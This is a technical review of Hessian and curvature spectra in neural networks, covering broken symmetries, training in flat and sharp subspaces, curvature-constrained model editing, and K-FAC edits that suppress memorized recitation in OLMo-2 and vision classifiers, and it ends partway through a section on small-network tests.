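Consider a network with two layers and no activation function, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. It has 2,000 weights, but its outputs depend only on the product W₂W₁, which has 100 entries. At least 1,900 independent directions in weight space therefore have no first-order effect on any output. To construct one, choose a 100 × 100 matrix A and take the small step

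δW₁ = AW₁, δW₂ = −W₂A.

To first order, the product changes by W₂AW₁ − W₂AW₁ = 0, because the change to the second layer cancels the change to the first. The Gauss-Newton matrix has zero curvature along every such direction, and so does the Hessian at a minimum. At least 95% of the eigenvalues are therefore zero, even if the network processes every input in the same way.

With a ReLU between the layers, the compensation is only partial. Suppose A mixes two hidden neurons. The second layer still cancels the change on inputs where both neurons are active or both are inactive, but not on inputs where exactly one is active. If only 1% of inputs activate exactly one, all of the direction's curvature comes from those inputs, and its participation ratio is at most 0.01. The direction looks idiosyncratic by that measure, even though the network may not have memorized anything.

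Kühn and Rosenow propose in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (a 2026 conference abstract) that weakly broken symmetries produce the bulk. In linear networks, rotating one layer's output and reversing the rotation in the next layer is an exact symmetry, which gives eigenvalues of exactly zero. Non-linear activation functions weakly break this symmetry and turn the zeros into many small eigenvalues. In a multi-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the eigenvectors with low eigenvalues aligned with the symmetry directions.

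Such alignment is informative only if it is higher than chance. In the linear example above, a random direction already has about 95% of its squared length in the symmetry directions.

A researcher can compute these directions from the weights alone and measure how much of an eigenvector lies within them. Exact redundancy is easier to recognise, because a small step along an exactly redundant direction leaves the outputs unchanged on every input, including random noise, while a step along a private direction changes the output on at least one example.

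### Broken symmetry as a source of bulk and outliers

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) attributes both the bulk and the outliers to symmetries of the Hessian. The ten class means discussed earlier, where each pair has a dot product of 0.1, illustrate this. Exchanging any two classes leaves their matrix unchanged, so nine of its eigenvalues must be equal (each is 0.09). If the dot products differ slightly, these nine eigenvalues separate but stay close together.

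Arjevani applies this to a three-layer network that classifies points from k Gaussian clusters with randomly placed centres. The analysis starts from a nearby idealized problem in which the centres lie at right angles and only 2k − 1 eigenvalues are well away from zero. Restoring the original centres splits a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues into separate outliers. With 15 clusters, 15 inputs and 30 neurons in each hidden layer, the network has 1,800 weights, but symmetry leaves only 29 directions with substantial curvature.

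The large bulk near zero persists when there are far more examples than weights, and even when the loss is an average over the whole data distribution. No single example affects that average, so memorized examples cannot explain this bulk.

Arjevani finds that the familiar symmetries of the weights, such as doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, generally explain only a small part of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues. One example is a regression network with equal numbers of inputs and neurons per hidden layer. With ten of each, the network has 231 weights, and its Hessian has at least 120 zero eigenvalues at the minima studied, but rescaling neurons accounts for only 20 of them.

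The other 100 flat directions arise because, at these minima, the second hidden layer almost never receives negative inputs, so its ReLUs have no effect and the last two layers behave like the linear network above. Arjevani's account and Kühn and Rosenow's therefore differ less than they seem to.

ReLU can also make measured curvature too low. In Arjevani's example, the average of ReLU(x − w) over standard normal inputs x has a second derivative of about 0.40 at w = 0. Software that computes the second derivative separately for each input returns zero, because the function for each input is two straight lines and the software misses the bend between them. Averaging the gradient over many inputs and comparing the result at two nearby values of w reveals the missing curvature. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this error because it uses only first derivatives of the network.

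### Weights that matter beyond second order

The loss L = x⁴ has second derivative 12x², which is zero at the minimum, x = 0. Yet moving x from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1, twenty times the increase from the same step along the earlier flat direction with curvature 0.1. If the loss is instead (x − 1)⁴, the curvature is still zero at the minimum, x = 1, but deleting the weight (setting x to 0) raises the loss from 0 to 1.

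Multiplying layers can produce this kind of flatness. If a network's output is w₁w₂ and the target is 0, the squared-error loss is ½w₁²w₂². At w₁ = w₂ = 0, every entry of the Hessian is zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both by t raises it to ½t⁴.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a measure that can distinguish these directions from redundant ones. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. The learning coefficient at scale ε is

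λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which describes how fast the region shrinks as ε falls. Along a quadratic direction, the width of the region is proportional to √ε, so the direction contributes ½. A separate quartic direction such as x⁴ contributes ¼, and a redundant direction contributes nothing. Twice the learning coefficient gives what Bushnaq and colleagues call the effective parameter count. The Hessian assigns zero curvature to both quartic and redundant directions.

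The result depends on the scale. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.01, the curvature at the minimum is 0.0002, and the two terms are equal at w = 0.01. At w = 0.1, the loss is about 100 times the quadratic term. They regard the choice of ε as an open problem.

A simpler test is to take steps of different sizes from a minimum and compare how much the loss rises. Doubling the step multiplies the rise by 4 along a quadratic direction and by 16 along a quartic one. Language models rarely finish training at a minimum, so Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with the squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original network's. This quantity always has a minimum at the current weights.

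The bulk also contains directions that are flat only for a particular dataset. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 50 outputs, but its incoming activations span only 60 dimensions on the training data. Changing the weights that read from the other 40 dimensions doesn't affect the layer's outputs on that data, which gives 40 × 50 = 2,000 flat directions. These directions look redundant, but they may affect the outputs on new inputs.

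### Rare features and private content

A general mechanism can have low curvature because it applies to few inputs. Suppose a language model applies a grammatical rule of a rare language to one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token has curvature 50 along the rule's direction. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the rule has a population curvature of 0.005. So does a memorized phrase that affects one token with the same curvature, and both have a participation ratio of 1/10,000. New sentences in the rare language would distinguish the two, because the outputs on those sentences would be sensitive to the rule's direction but not to the phrase's. A feature that affects many inputs weakly can also stay in the bulk, particularly if the sample is too small for the feature's curvature to exceed the detection threshold.

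Some features may lie below the outliers even though they serve many inputs. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, relabelled handwritten digits as odd or even and found only two large eigenvalues, although the images still formed ten clusters. A network presumably has to recognise several shapes to tell odd digits from even ones, and each shape appears in about a tenth of the images, yet the individual shapes did not produce their own outliers. In the simplified task of Ben Arous and colleagues, by contrast, four clusters with two labels did produce four outliers, although that result concerns the curvature of a single layer.

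Gur-Ari and colleagues also show how differences between individual examples produce bulk eigenvalues. They trained a softmax classifier without hidden layers on two clusters in 1,000 dimensions. If all the examples within each cluster are identical, 1,998 of the 2,000 eigenvalues are zero. Adding slight random variation to the examples makes many of these small but non-zero. Papyan found a consistent result with VGG11, where subtracting the differences between individual images eliminated the main bulk.

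Either result can occur without memorization, because examples can differ in ways that don't affect what the network learns. To attribute a direction to memorized content, a researcher would have to show that the curvature along it comes mostly from one example and that the network gets that example right only after training on it.

Memorization does not always remove the outliers. When Gur-Ari and colleagues trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, its Hessian still had ten large eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues, however, saw the gap below the largest eigenvalues disappear. The effect of random labels may therefore depend on the network or the training set-up.

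### Where training makes progress

If the bulk contained only private details and redundancy, training outside it should be enough to learn a dataset's general patterns. Gur-Ari and colleagues seemed to find evidence for this. Throughout training, they measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lay along the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k was the number of classes. In a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, this fraction started low and soon approached 1.

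For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that needs less compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the product Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 in the cases they list, and they estimate that it would be about 0.87 for a random vector within the top subspace. The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors stayed nearly the same for long periods, while the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly.

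They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small subspace. To first order, a small gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's squared length, so keeping only the part of the gradient in this subspace should lower the loss almost as much. However, they noted that updating the weights this way might change later training, and left the question for further study.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They started with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch. Once the full gradient's component in the top subspace averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued training in three ways: with ordinary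 SGD, with only the part of each update inside the top subspace, or with only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step.

Confining updates to the top subspace stopped the training loss from falling, and in the long run the loss slowly rose. Removing the top-subspace component, which made up most of each update, left training as effective as ordinary SGD. The networks still had much to learn when the switch was made, with training accuracy at about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

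The gradient can lie mostly along a direction that accounts for less than half of the loss. Consider a loss with two weights, L = ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies along the sharp direction x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Training only x therefore can't bring the loss below 0.125. Ordinary SGD makes steady progress along y, but random differences between batches keep pushing x away from zero, and the steep slope along x dominates the gradient.

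Song and colleagues confirmed the role of this noise by switching to gradients computed on the full dataset. The alignment with the top subspace vanished almost at once and returned when they switched back to SGD. With large steps, the alignment appeared even without batch noise, because the weights oscillated across the steep directions. Training still failed in that case when updates were confined to the top subspace, and it also failed with momentum and with Adam under the same restriction.

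They also measured how far each optimizer moved the weights relative to the gradient in each subspace, averaged over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer on full batches:

| Optimizer | Effective learning rate in the top subspace | Effective learning rate in the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
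| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Higher rates in the bulk were only correlated with faster training, but *BSFA* (2025) changed the rates in the bulk and the top subspace separately. Scaling the updates in the bulk markedly affected training speed, while scaling those in the top subspace had little effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several workers train copies of a network separately and periodically average them. The top subspace may matter more for the sharpness of the solution. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* derives a correction for batch noise in these directions that brings the sharpness under full-batch training closer to that under SGD.

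Test accuracy is better evidence than training loss of whether the networks learned general patterns in the bulk, since a network can also lower its training loss by memorizing a few thousand examples. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) barred updates from the top subspace from the start of training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training frequently diverged at larger learning rates, but when it remained stable, test accuracy often equalled or exceeded that of ordinary SGD. Memorizing the training images would not by itself produce this accuracy on new ones, so updates in the bulk must also build features that many inputs share.

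In these experiments, however, the bulk is everything outside a few leading eigenvectors, usually two or ten, so the useful updates could lie just below the outliers rather than among the flattest directions. A direction that is flat during training may also become sharp once the network relies on it, so knowing which directions produce progress during training is not enough to show where the finished network stores what it learned.

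The word "bulk" has another meaning in this literature. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies the Jacobian of the final weights with respect to the initial ones, and finds that training makes no progress when confined to the bulk of that matrix. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who studied the bulk of the Hessian.

### Adding edits to flat directions

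Two recent methods for changing language models assume that new content can safely be added along flat directions. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses K-FAC to estimate curvature on a reference dataset that represents the abilities to be preserved, then removes the high-curvature part of every update. On standard editing benchmarks, the edits usually succeeded, while other abilities declined by less than 1% on average.

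In *CurvDelta*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) restricted each layer's total change ΔW to directions built from low-eigenvalue eigenvectors of both K-FAC factors. They used this method to teach models mathematics and programming and to remove chosen knowledge. On two unlearning benchmarks, the models retained other knowledge about as well as models retrained from scratch.

These results seem to conflict with experiments in which deleting the low-curvature part of a language model's weights damages its recall of facts and its arithmetic. If flat directions contain these abilities, changing the weights there ought to be dangerous. But the damage depends on the distance moved as well as on the curvature. Under the quadratic approximation and K-FAC, Xiao and colleagues show that a layer's change raises their measure of damage by at most

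½κ‖ΔW‖²,

where κ is the largest curvature among the permitted directions. If κ = 0.001, an edit of length 1 costs at most 0.0005. Deleting a component of length 50 could cost 1.25, or 2,500 times as much, if the approximation still holds over that distance.

The effect of a change also depends on its direction. A random edit adds something to the bulk but leaves nearly all of its existing content in place, while deletion removes that content. Suppose there are a million flat directions, and one of them is used only by a single memorized fact, whose own loss has curvature 50 along it. A random edit of length 1 has an average squared component of one millionth along that direction, so under a quadratic approximation it raises the loss on the fact by about 0.000025. Deletion removes the fact's entire component along that direction. If that component has length 1, the same approximation gives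 a rise of 25.

The choice of data may also hide some of the damage that edits cause. Xiao and colleagues measure curvature on 256 samples of web text, so an edit could overwrite a fact absent from those samples without violating the constraint. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the abilities Ikram and colleagues tested after editing included school mathematics, and Xiao and colleagues tested factual recall.

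Successful edits also provide some evidence about what the bulk contains. An edit has to change the output on its own prompts, which a redundant direction cannot do, so the bulk must contain directions that strongly affect those prompts but hardly affect the reference text. This shows that a model has room for narrowly used content in its flat directions, but not that ordinary training stores such content there.

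## Removing low-curvature directions from language models

Researchers can find out what training has stored in a model's flat directions by deleting the flat part of the weights and seeing which behaviours fail. Merullo and colleagues did this in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. Their edit stopped most recitation of memorized text but hardly changed scores on most tests of logic. Scores on factual recall and arithmetic fell by an amount in between. They conclude that sharp directions hold mechanisms that many inputs share, and that flat directions mainly serve recitation and other narrow behaviours.

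### How the edit works

The edit is a projection onto top directions, meaning that it keeps only the part of the weights lying along high-curvature eigenvectors. It treats each weight matrix W separately:

1. Compute K-FAC's two factors, the activation covariance A and the gradient covariance G, from about 20 million tokens of training text.
2. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ.
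3. For every pair, compute the coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ, which says how much of W lies along uᵢvⱼᵀ.
4. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, their curvature according to K-FAC.
5. Keep pairs from the top of the ranking until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total.
6. Set all other coefficients to zero and rebuild the matrix by adding up the remaining Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.

Take a matrix W with rows (5, −1) and (2, 0). Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 along u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), and A has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5 along v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. The ranking is then:

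| Pair | Curvature | Coefficient | Cumulative share of curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 12 | 2.83 | 69% |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 3 | 1.41 | 86% |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 2 | 4.24 | 97% |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.5 | 1.41 | 100% |

A 60% threshold keeps only the top pair, and the edited matrix has rows (2, 2) and (0, 0). An 80% threshold keeps two pairs and gives rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). A 90% threshold keeps three pairs and gives rows (5, −1) and (1, 1).

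The ranking ignores the size of the coefficients. At 80%, the edit deletes the largest one, 4.24. Under the quadratic approximation, deleting a coefficient C raises the loss by ½λμC². That increase is 18 for the deleted coefficient but 3 for the coefficient of u₂v₁ᵀ, which the edit keeps. The edit therefore removes whatever lies in the flattest directions, even when removing other content would raise the loss less. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project to reproduce the work on the smaller OLMo-2 model, proposes ranking by λμC² instead. It lists the original results as targets but reports none of its own.

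Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32 layers in the model with 7 billion weights, keeping 60% of the curvature. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's internal vector separately. They edited two of the MLP's three matrices, the gate and up projections, which read from that vector.

### The effect on recitation

To measure recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from the training text for which the model, given 64 tokens, produced the next 48 exactly. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They used half of the passages to choose the settings and the other half to test the result. They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations, which they had not used for any method before the test.

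They compared the edit with two alternatives. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, BalancedSubnet, which needs a list of memorized passages. It learns which individual weights to delete so that the model fails on those passages, with a penalty for deleting weights that matter for other text. The second, singular-value truncation, writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and deletes those with the smallest singular values, without needing any data. A piece's singular value measures how strongly the matrix amplifies that piece's input direction.

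| | Original | K-FAC edit | Singular-value truncation | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 7B: quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| 7B: perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |
| 1B: training passages recited | 98.5% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 1B: quotations recited | 98.5% | 27.7% | 39.6% | 57.0% |
| 1B: perplexity | 23.19 | 26.53 | 26.94 | 25.41 |

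Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means that the loss on ordinary text grew by about 0.18, a noticeable increase for an edit to three layers.

The K-FAC edit looks better in the quoted examples than BalancedSubnet, which is designed to remove a given list of passages. When BalancedSubnet detects memorized text, it often makes the model repeat a meaningless word, whereas the K-FAC edit usually leaves a plausible continuation. On ordinary text, though, BalancedSubnet kept the ranking of the ten most likely next tokens closer to the original model's, scoring 0.97 out of 1 against 0.91 for the K-FAC edit. It also had the lowest perplexity of the three methods in the smaller model.

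Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested Second Order Unlearning, which removes sharp weights rather than flat directions. It approximates the Hessian to find and delete the weights most critical to memorized sequences. In a small language model trained on some deliberately altered passages, it cut recitation of them from 13.06% to 1.34%, while perplexity rose from 56.87 to 58.89. Both approaches can work because the same direction can be sharp for one passage and flat for the corpus.

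A single wrong token makes an exact recitation fail. If each token independently had a 93% chance of staying correct after the edit, only about 3% of 48-token passages would still be recited exactly, compared with 56% of the eight-token quotations. The fall to 16.1% on quotations is therefore stronger evidence of damage to memorized content than the fall to 3.4% on longer passages.

Pruning that ignores curvature can also disrupt recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that pruning redundant attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, suppressed verbatim recitation in two Pythia models and GPT-2-XL. So if a model stops reciting passages after low-curvature directions are removed, that is weak evidence that those directions stored the passages. The model may have stopped because recitation requires many of its parts to work precisely.

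Some of the memorized content probably remains in the edited model. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. It also doubled after the other two edits. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

Greedy decoding also gives the model only one chance to recite each passage. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a different editing method more strictly. They generated 21 outputs per prompt by greedy decoding, beam search and random sampling, and counted a passage as recovered if any output came close to it. After their edit, 24.45% of 634 passages in OLMo-7B were still recoverable. The K-FAC edit would probably score worse on such a test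 than it does under greedy decoding alone, and could not score better.

### Logic, facts and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks and compared its scores with the original model's:

| Kind of test | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
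| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, provides the cleanest comparison. When the model had to answer from memory, its score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, its score fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. Both tests use the same kind of question, so most of the damage seems to be to the model's ability to retrieve facts from its weights rather than its ability to understand questions or produce answers.

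The damage to arithmetic was also specific. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the score fell from 67.5% to 44.7% after the K-FAC edit but only to 61.0% after BalancedSubnet, even though BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more. A general decline in model quality therefore can't explain the K-FAC result. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out the same reasoning as the original and correctly wrote the final step as 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260.

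Some individual results fall outside the ranges in the table. The edited model's score on a test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original, and its score on a test of counting objects fell to 63% of the original. Both tests belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning tasks on which the average score fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%.

The evidence that removing these directions preserves logic is weaker than the evidence that it harms arithmetic, partly because a model can score well above zero on many of the tasks by guessing. In a task that asks whether a series of moves returns to its starting point, the score fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, so the model kept 88% of it. But guessing would give about 50%, so the model lost about 40% of its advantage over chance. Guessing does not raise recitation scores in this way, so comparing the share of each score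 that the model kept exaggerates the contrast between recitation and logic.

The clearest improvement was on Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2%, or 12 more correct answers out of 250. Merullo and colleagues illustrate it with the expression "False or not (True) and False". The original model evaluates this as true, and the edited model correctly evaluates it as false. But the edited model groups the terms in the wrong order and evaluates one of them incorrectly, so the right answer here isn't a sign of better reasoning.

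The edit also changes only two matrices in each of three layers. The model could do its logical reasoning in the other 29 layers, in the attention heads or in the unedited MLP matrix. The intact scores show that the model did not need the deleted directions for the tests, but not whether it needed the directions that the edit kept. A direct test would delete the sharp directions instead and check whether logical reasoning failed. The result would show something about shared mechanisms only if the deletion harmed logical reasoning more than its effect on perplexity would predict.

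### Rare facts and fragile sums

The effect on facts varied with how common they are. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by a few points or not at all. Accuracy on one of the rarest, the link between companies and their chief executives, dropped by 78% relative to the original model. The ranking from common to rare comes from a study of an earlier OLMo model with different training data. It reflects how readily each relation takes a simple linear form inside the model, which is only a proxy for frequency.

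The averaging argument predicts this pattern if the model uses separate directions for separate facts. The edit would then sort facts by how often predicting the sampled text requires them, even if the model retrieves them all in the same way. This supports the idea that population curvature reflects prevalence, but it makes the division into "memorization" and "reasoning" less natural, because the model memorizes both common and rare facts.

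Arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may use many narrow rules that each cover a small range of numbers. Merullo and colleagues grant that flat directions could instead contain precise and sophisticated structure. A general procedure for addition would have low population curvature if few of the 20 million tokens required it, as would the grammar of a rare language. Arithmetic could also be less tolerant of errors than other skills, because a small disturbance is more likely to change one digit of a sum than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

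Recomputing the covariances on text full of arithmetic could help distinguish these explanations. If the model has a general procedure, the procedure's directions should become sharp and stay sharp on sums the model has never seen. If it uses narrow rules or memorized sums, each direction should matter for only a few problems, and its participation ratio should be low even within arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues also found evidence in the activations. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did. The differences are moderate, so both kinds of text activate both ends of the spectrum. In the edited layers, activations for arithmetic problems resembled those for memorized passages, and activations for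 open-book questions resembled those for ordinary text. The degree of resemblance closely matched how much the edit lowered performance on each task.

This result may partly reflect how unusual the text is. Text unlike the sample will tend to activate the eigenvectors of A with small eigenvalues more strongly, whether or not the model has memorized it. Many of the memorized passages that Merullo and colleagues print are lists of numbers, web-page boilerplate or HTML tutorials, and bare sums are also far from typical prose. Comparing memorized boilerplate with boilerplate the model has never seen would show how much of the difference comes from memorization.

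### Image classifiers with random labels

In language models, it is often unclear whether a behaviour counts as memorization. Merullo and colleagues studied a clearer case in a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million weights. They trained it on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training images. They then edited the first and last of its 12 layers, keeping 75% of the curvature.

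| | Original | K-FAC edit | Singular-value truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Validation accuracy | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The recovery of true labels is the study's most persuasive result. An edit that merely damaged the network would erase the memorized wrong labels, but it wouldn't make the network classify two thirds of the mislabelled images correctly. The network must have kept general features that suited those images, but the memorized labels overrode them. Accuracy on new images also improved. A network trained without any wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

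Merullo and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier with different strengths of weight decay. With stronger decay, memorized and ordinary images generally used more distinct parts of the spectrum, with a large jump in separation around the standard setting of 0.3. The link between flatness and memorization therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, and it could be weaker in a model trained with less weight decay.

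### Whether the cut needs curvature

Singular-value truncation poses the biggest problem for the curvature account. In the 7B model, it reduced recitation about as much as the K-FAC edit, with slightly lower perplexity and without using activations or gradients. Its best settings also differed considerably from those of the K-FAC edit, with the main cut in the gate projection of layer 21. If a method that ignores curvature works about as well, the K-FAC edit's success can't by itself show that curvature is what distinguishes memorized content.

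Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may delete similar directions. Training could make a matrix most strongly amplify the input directions that are most common in the data, which would align its leading singular vectors with the leading eigenvectors of A. They did not test this alignment, and it is not guaranteed. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, keeping only the larger singular value gives rows of about (5.0, −0.9) and (1.9, −0.3), close to the original matrix. The K-FAC edit with a threshold of 60% also keeps one rank-one piece, but its rows are very different: (2, 2) and (0, 0).

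The two orderings clearly differ in at least one part of real language models, the unembedding layer. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compared ways of removing directions from this layer in ten models. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing a random 20%. Choosing the 20% by their expected effect on the Fisher approximation, which combines curvature with the size of the deleted component, raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 less than choosing at random. Directions with small singular values therefore tended to be important in this layer, contrary to the assumption behind truncation.

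MLP matrices may behave differently, and that experiment measured general loss, not recitation, but its control would also be useful for the K-FAC edit. Researchers could delete random directions until perplexity reached 22.84, then measure recitation. If most recitation disappeared, its fragility would explain the result. If recitation stayed largely intact, the choice of directions would matter, and researchers could then ask whether it is better to choose them by curvature or by singular value.

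Three existing results favour curvature over singular values. In the 1B model, 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. In the image classifier, curvature did better on both true labels and validation accuracy. In OLMo-2, it separated memorized from ordinary text more consistently across the spectrum. Benchmark scores might show a further difference, but Merullo and colleagues report them only for the K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet. If singular-value truncation also harmed arithmetic and spared logic, that pattern would no longer be distinctive evidence about flat directions.

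### A ranking without a boundary

Curvature ranks the directions within a matrix, but Merullo and colleagues needed another way to choose which matrices to edit. They tried early, middle and late layers, alone and in combinations of up to three, with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and used known memorized passages to choose the best combination. Goodfire's explainer says the edit needs no examples of what to forget, but acknowledges in a note that the search used them. Because of this search, the result shows only that flat directions in some layers matter especially for recitation, which may not be true of flat directions throughout the model.

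Later work gives further reasons for caution. Bernstein and colleagues studied small networks, where they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix, and found that the separation depended on the layer and on the data used for the matrix. K-FAC itself may be less of a concern. Ikram and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on pictures of clothing, restricting its updates to flat directions estimated in several ways. The trade-off between old and new skills was nearly as good with K-FAC as with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, which came close to the full Hessian. But that test involved adding content to a small network, and K-FAC could still misplace individual directions in a large one.

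The threshold is also unrelated to the gap between bulk and outliers. It is a share of total curvature, so where it falls depends on how curvature is distributed. In the earlier example, one shared direction has curvature 1 and 1,000 private directions have curvature 0.05 each. The total is 51, so a threshold of 60% keeps the shared direction and 592 of the private ones, although the only gap in the spectrum comes after the first direction. If a matrix instead has outliers of 100, 40 and 20 above a bulk that adds up to 10, the same threshold keeps the first two outliers and deletes the third along with the whole bulk.

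The experiments show no sign of a natural cutoff. In OLMo-2's activations, the preference for memorized text changed steadily from the top tenth of the eigenvectors through two middle bands to the bottom half. Losses on different tasks also varied by degree, with factual recall and arithmetic between logic and recitation. Ikram and colleagues found a similar tolerance in the choice of cutoff when they added facts to Llama-3-8B. The model's other abilities were preserved reasonably well even when they protected only the sharpest directions that make up half of the total curvature.

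Merullo and colleagues showed that, in the layers they chose, behaviours that the model uses more narrowly tend to depend more on flat directions, though arithmetic may be an exception. This supports using curvature to compare directions within a matrix, but it doesn't establish an eigenvalue above which a direction must be shared, or give a reason to treat the edge of the bulk as the line between general mechanisms and memorized content.

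## Stricter tests on small networks with known memorized data

It is hard to establish which of a language model's outputs depend on memorization, and K-FAC only approximates the curvature. Bernstein and colleagues avoid both problems by planting examples that a network can fit only by memorizing them, and by using networks small enough to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. Most of their experiments use ResNet-20, an image classifier whose standard version has about 270,000 weights. Its largest layers have 36,864 weights each, so even the largest Fisher matrices have only 1.4 billion entries.

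The edit again projects onto top directions, here the top k eigenvectors of a layer's Fisher matrix. Bernstein and colleagues vary k and re-estimate the batch normalization averages after every edit, because outdated averages could damage the network on their own. If memorized content lies in flat directions, then for some k the network should still classify ordinary images but fail on the planted ones.

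### Images of random noise

In the first setting, the planted examples are 500 Gaussian-noise images added to CIFAR-10. Nothing in the noise predicts the assigned label, so the network has to memorize the label for each image. It gave all 500 their assigned labels and reached 84.3% accuracy on new photographs.

In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%, with chance at 10%. The standard first layer has 432 weights, so 45 is about a tenth of its directions. In the last layer, the projection didn't separate the two kinds of image at any k. Neural collapse may explain this. If the earlier layers map a noise image to the same activations as photographs of its assigned class, the last layer cannot treat it differently.

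The first-layer result can be explained without memorization. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in photographs but are unrelated in Gaussian noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95 in photographs and 0 in noise. Photographs then have variance 1.95 along the sum of the two pixels and 0.05 along their difference, while noise has variance 1 along both. If noise makes up 1% of the images, it accounts for 0.5% of the total variance along the sum and 17% along the difference. If gradients were similar for both kinds of image, the first layer's curvature would follow the same pattern, so noise images would contribute mostly to flat directions even if the network had never been trained on them.

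Deleting those directions would also blur the noise images before they reached the later layers, so the network would fail on them no matter where it stored the memorized labels. Computing the contributions of noise images that the network was not trained on would show how much of the separation comes from memorization.

### Photographs with wrong labels

The second setting avoids this difficulty because the memorized images are ordinary photographs. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. The network learned all of these wrong labels and classified 73.4% of new photographs correctly.

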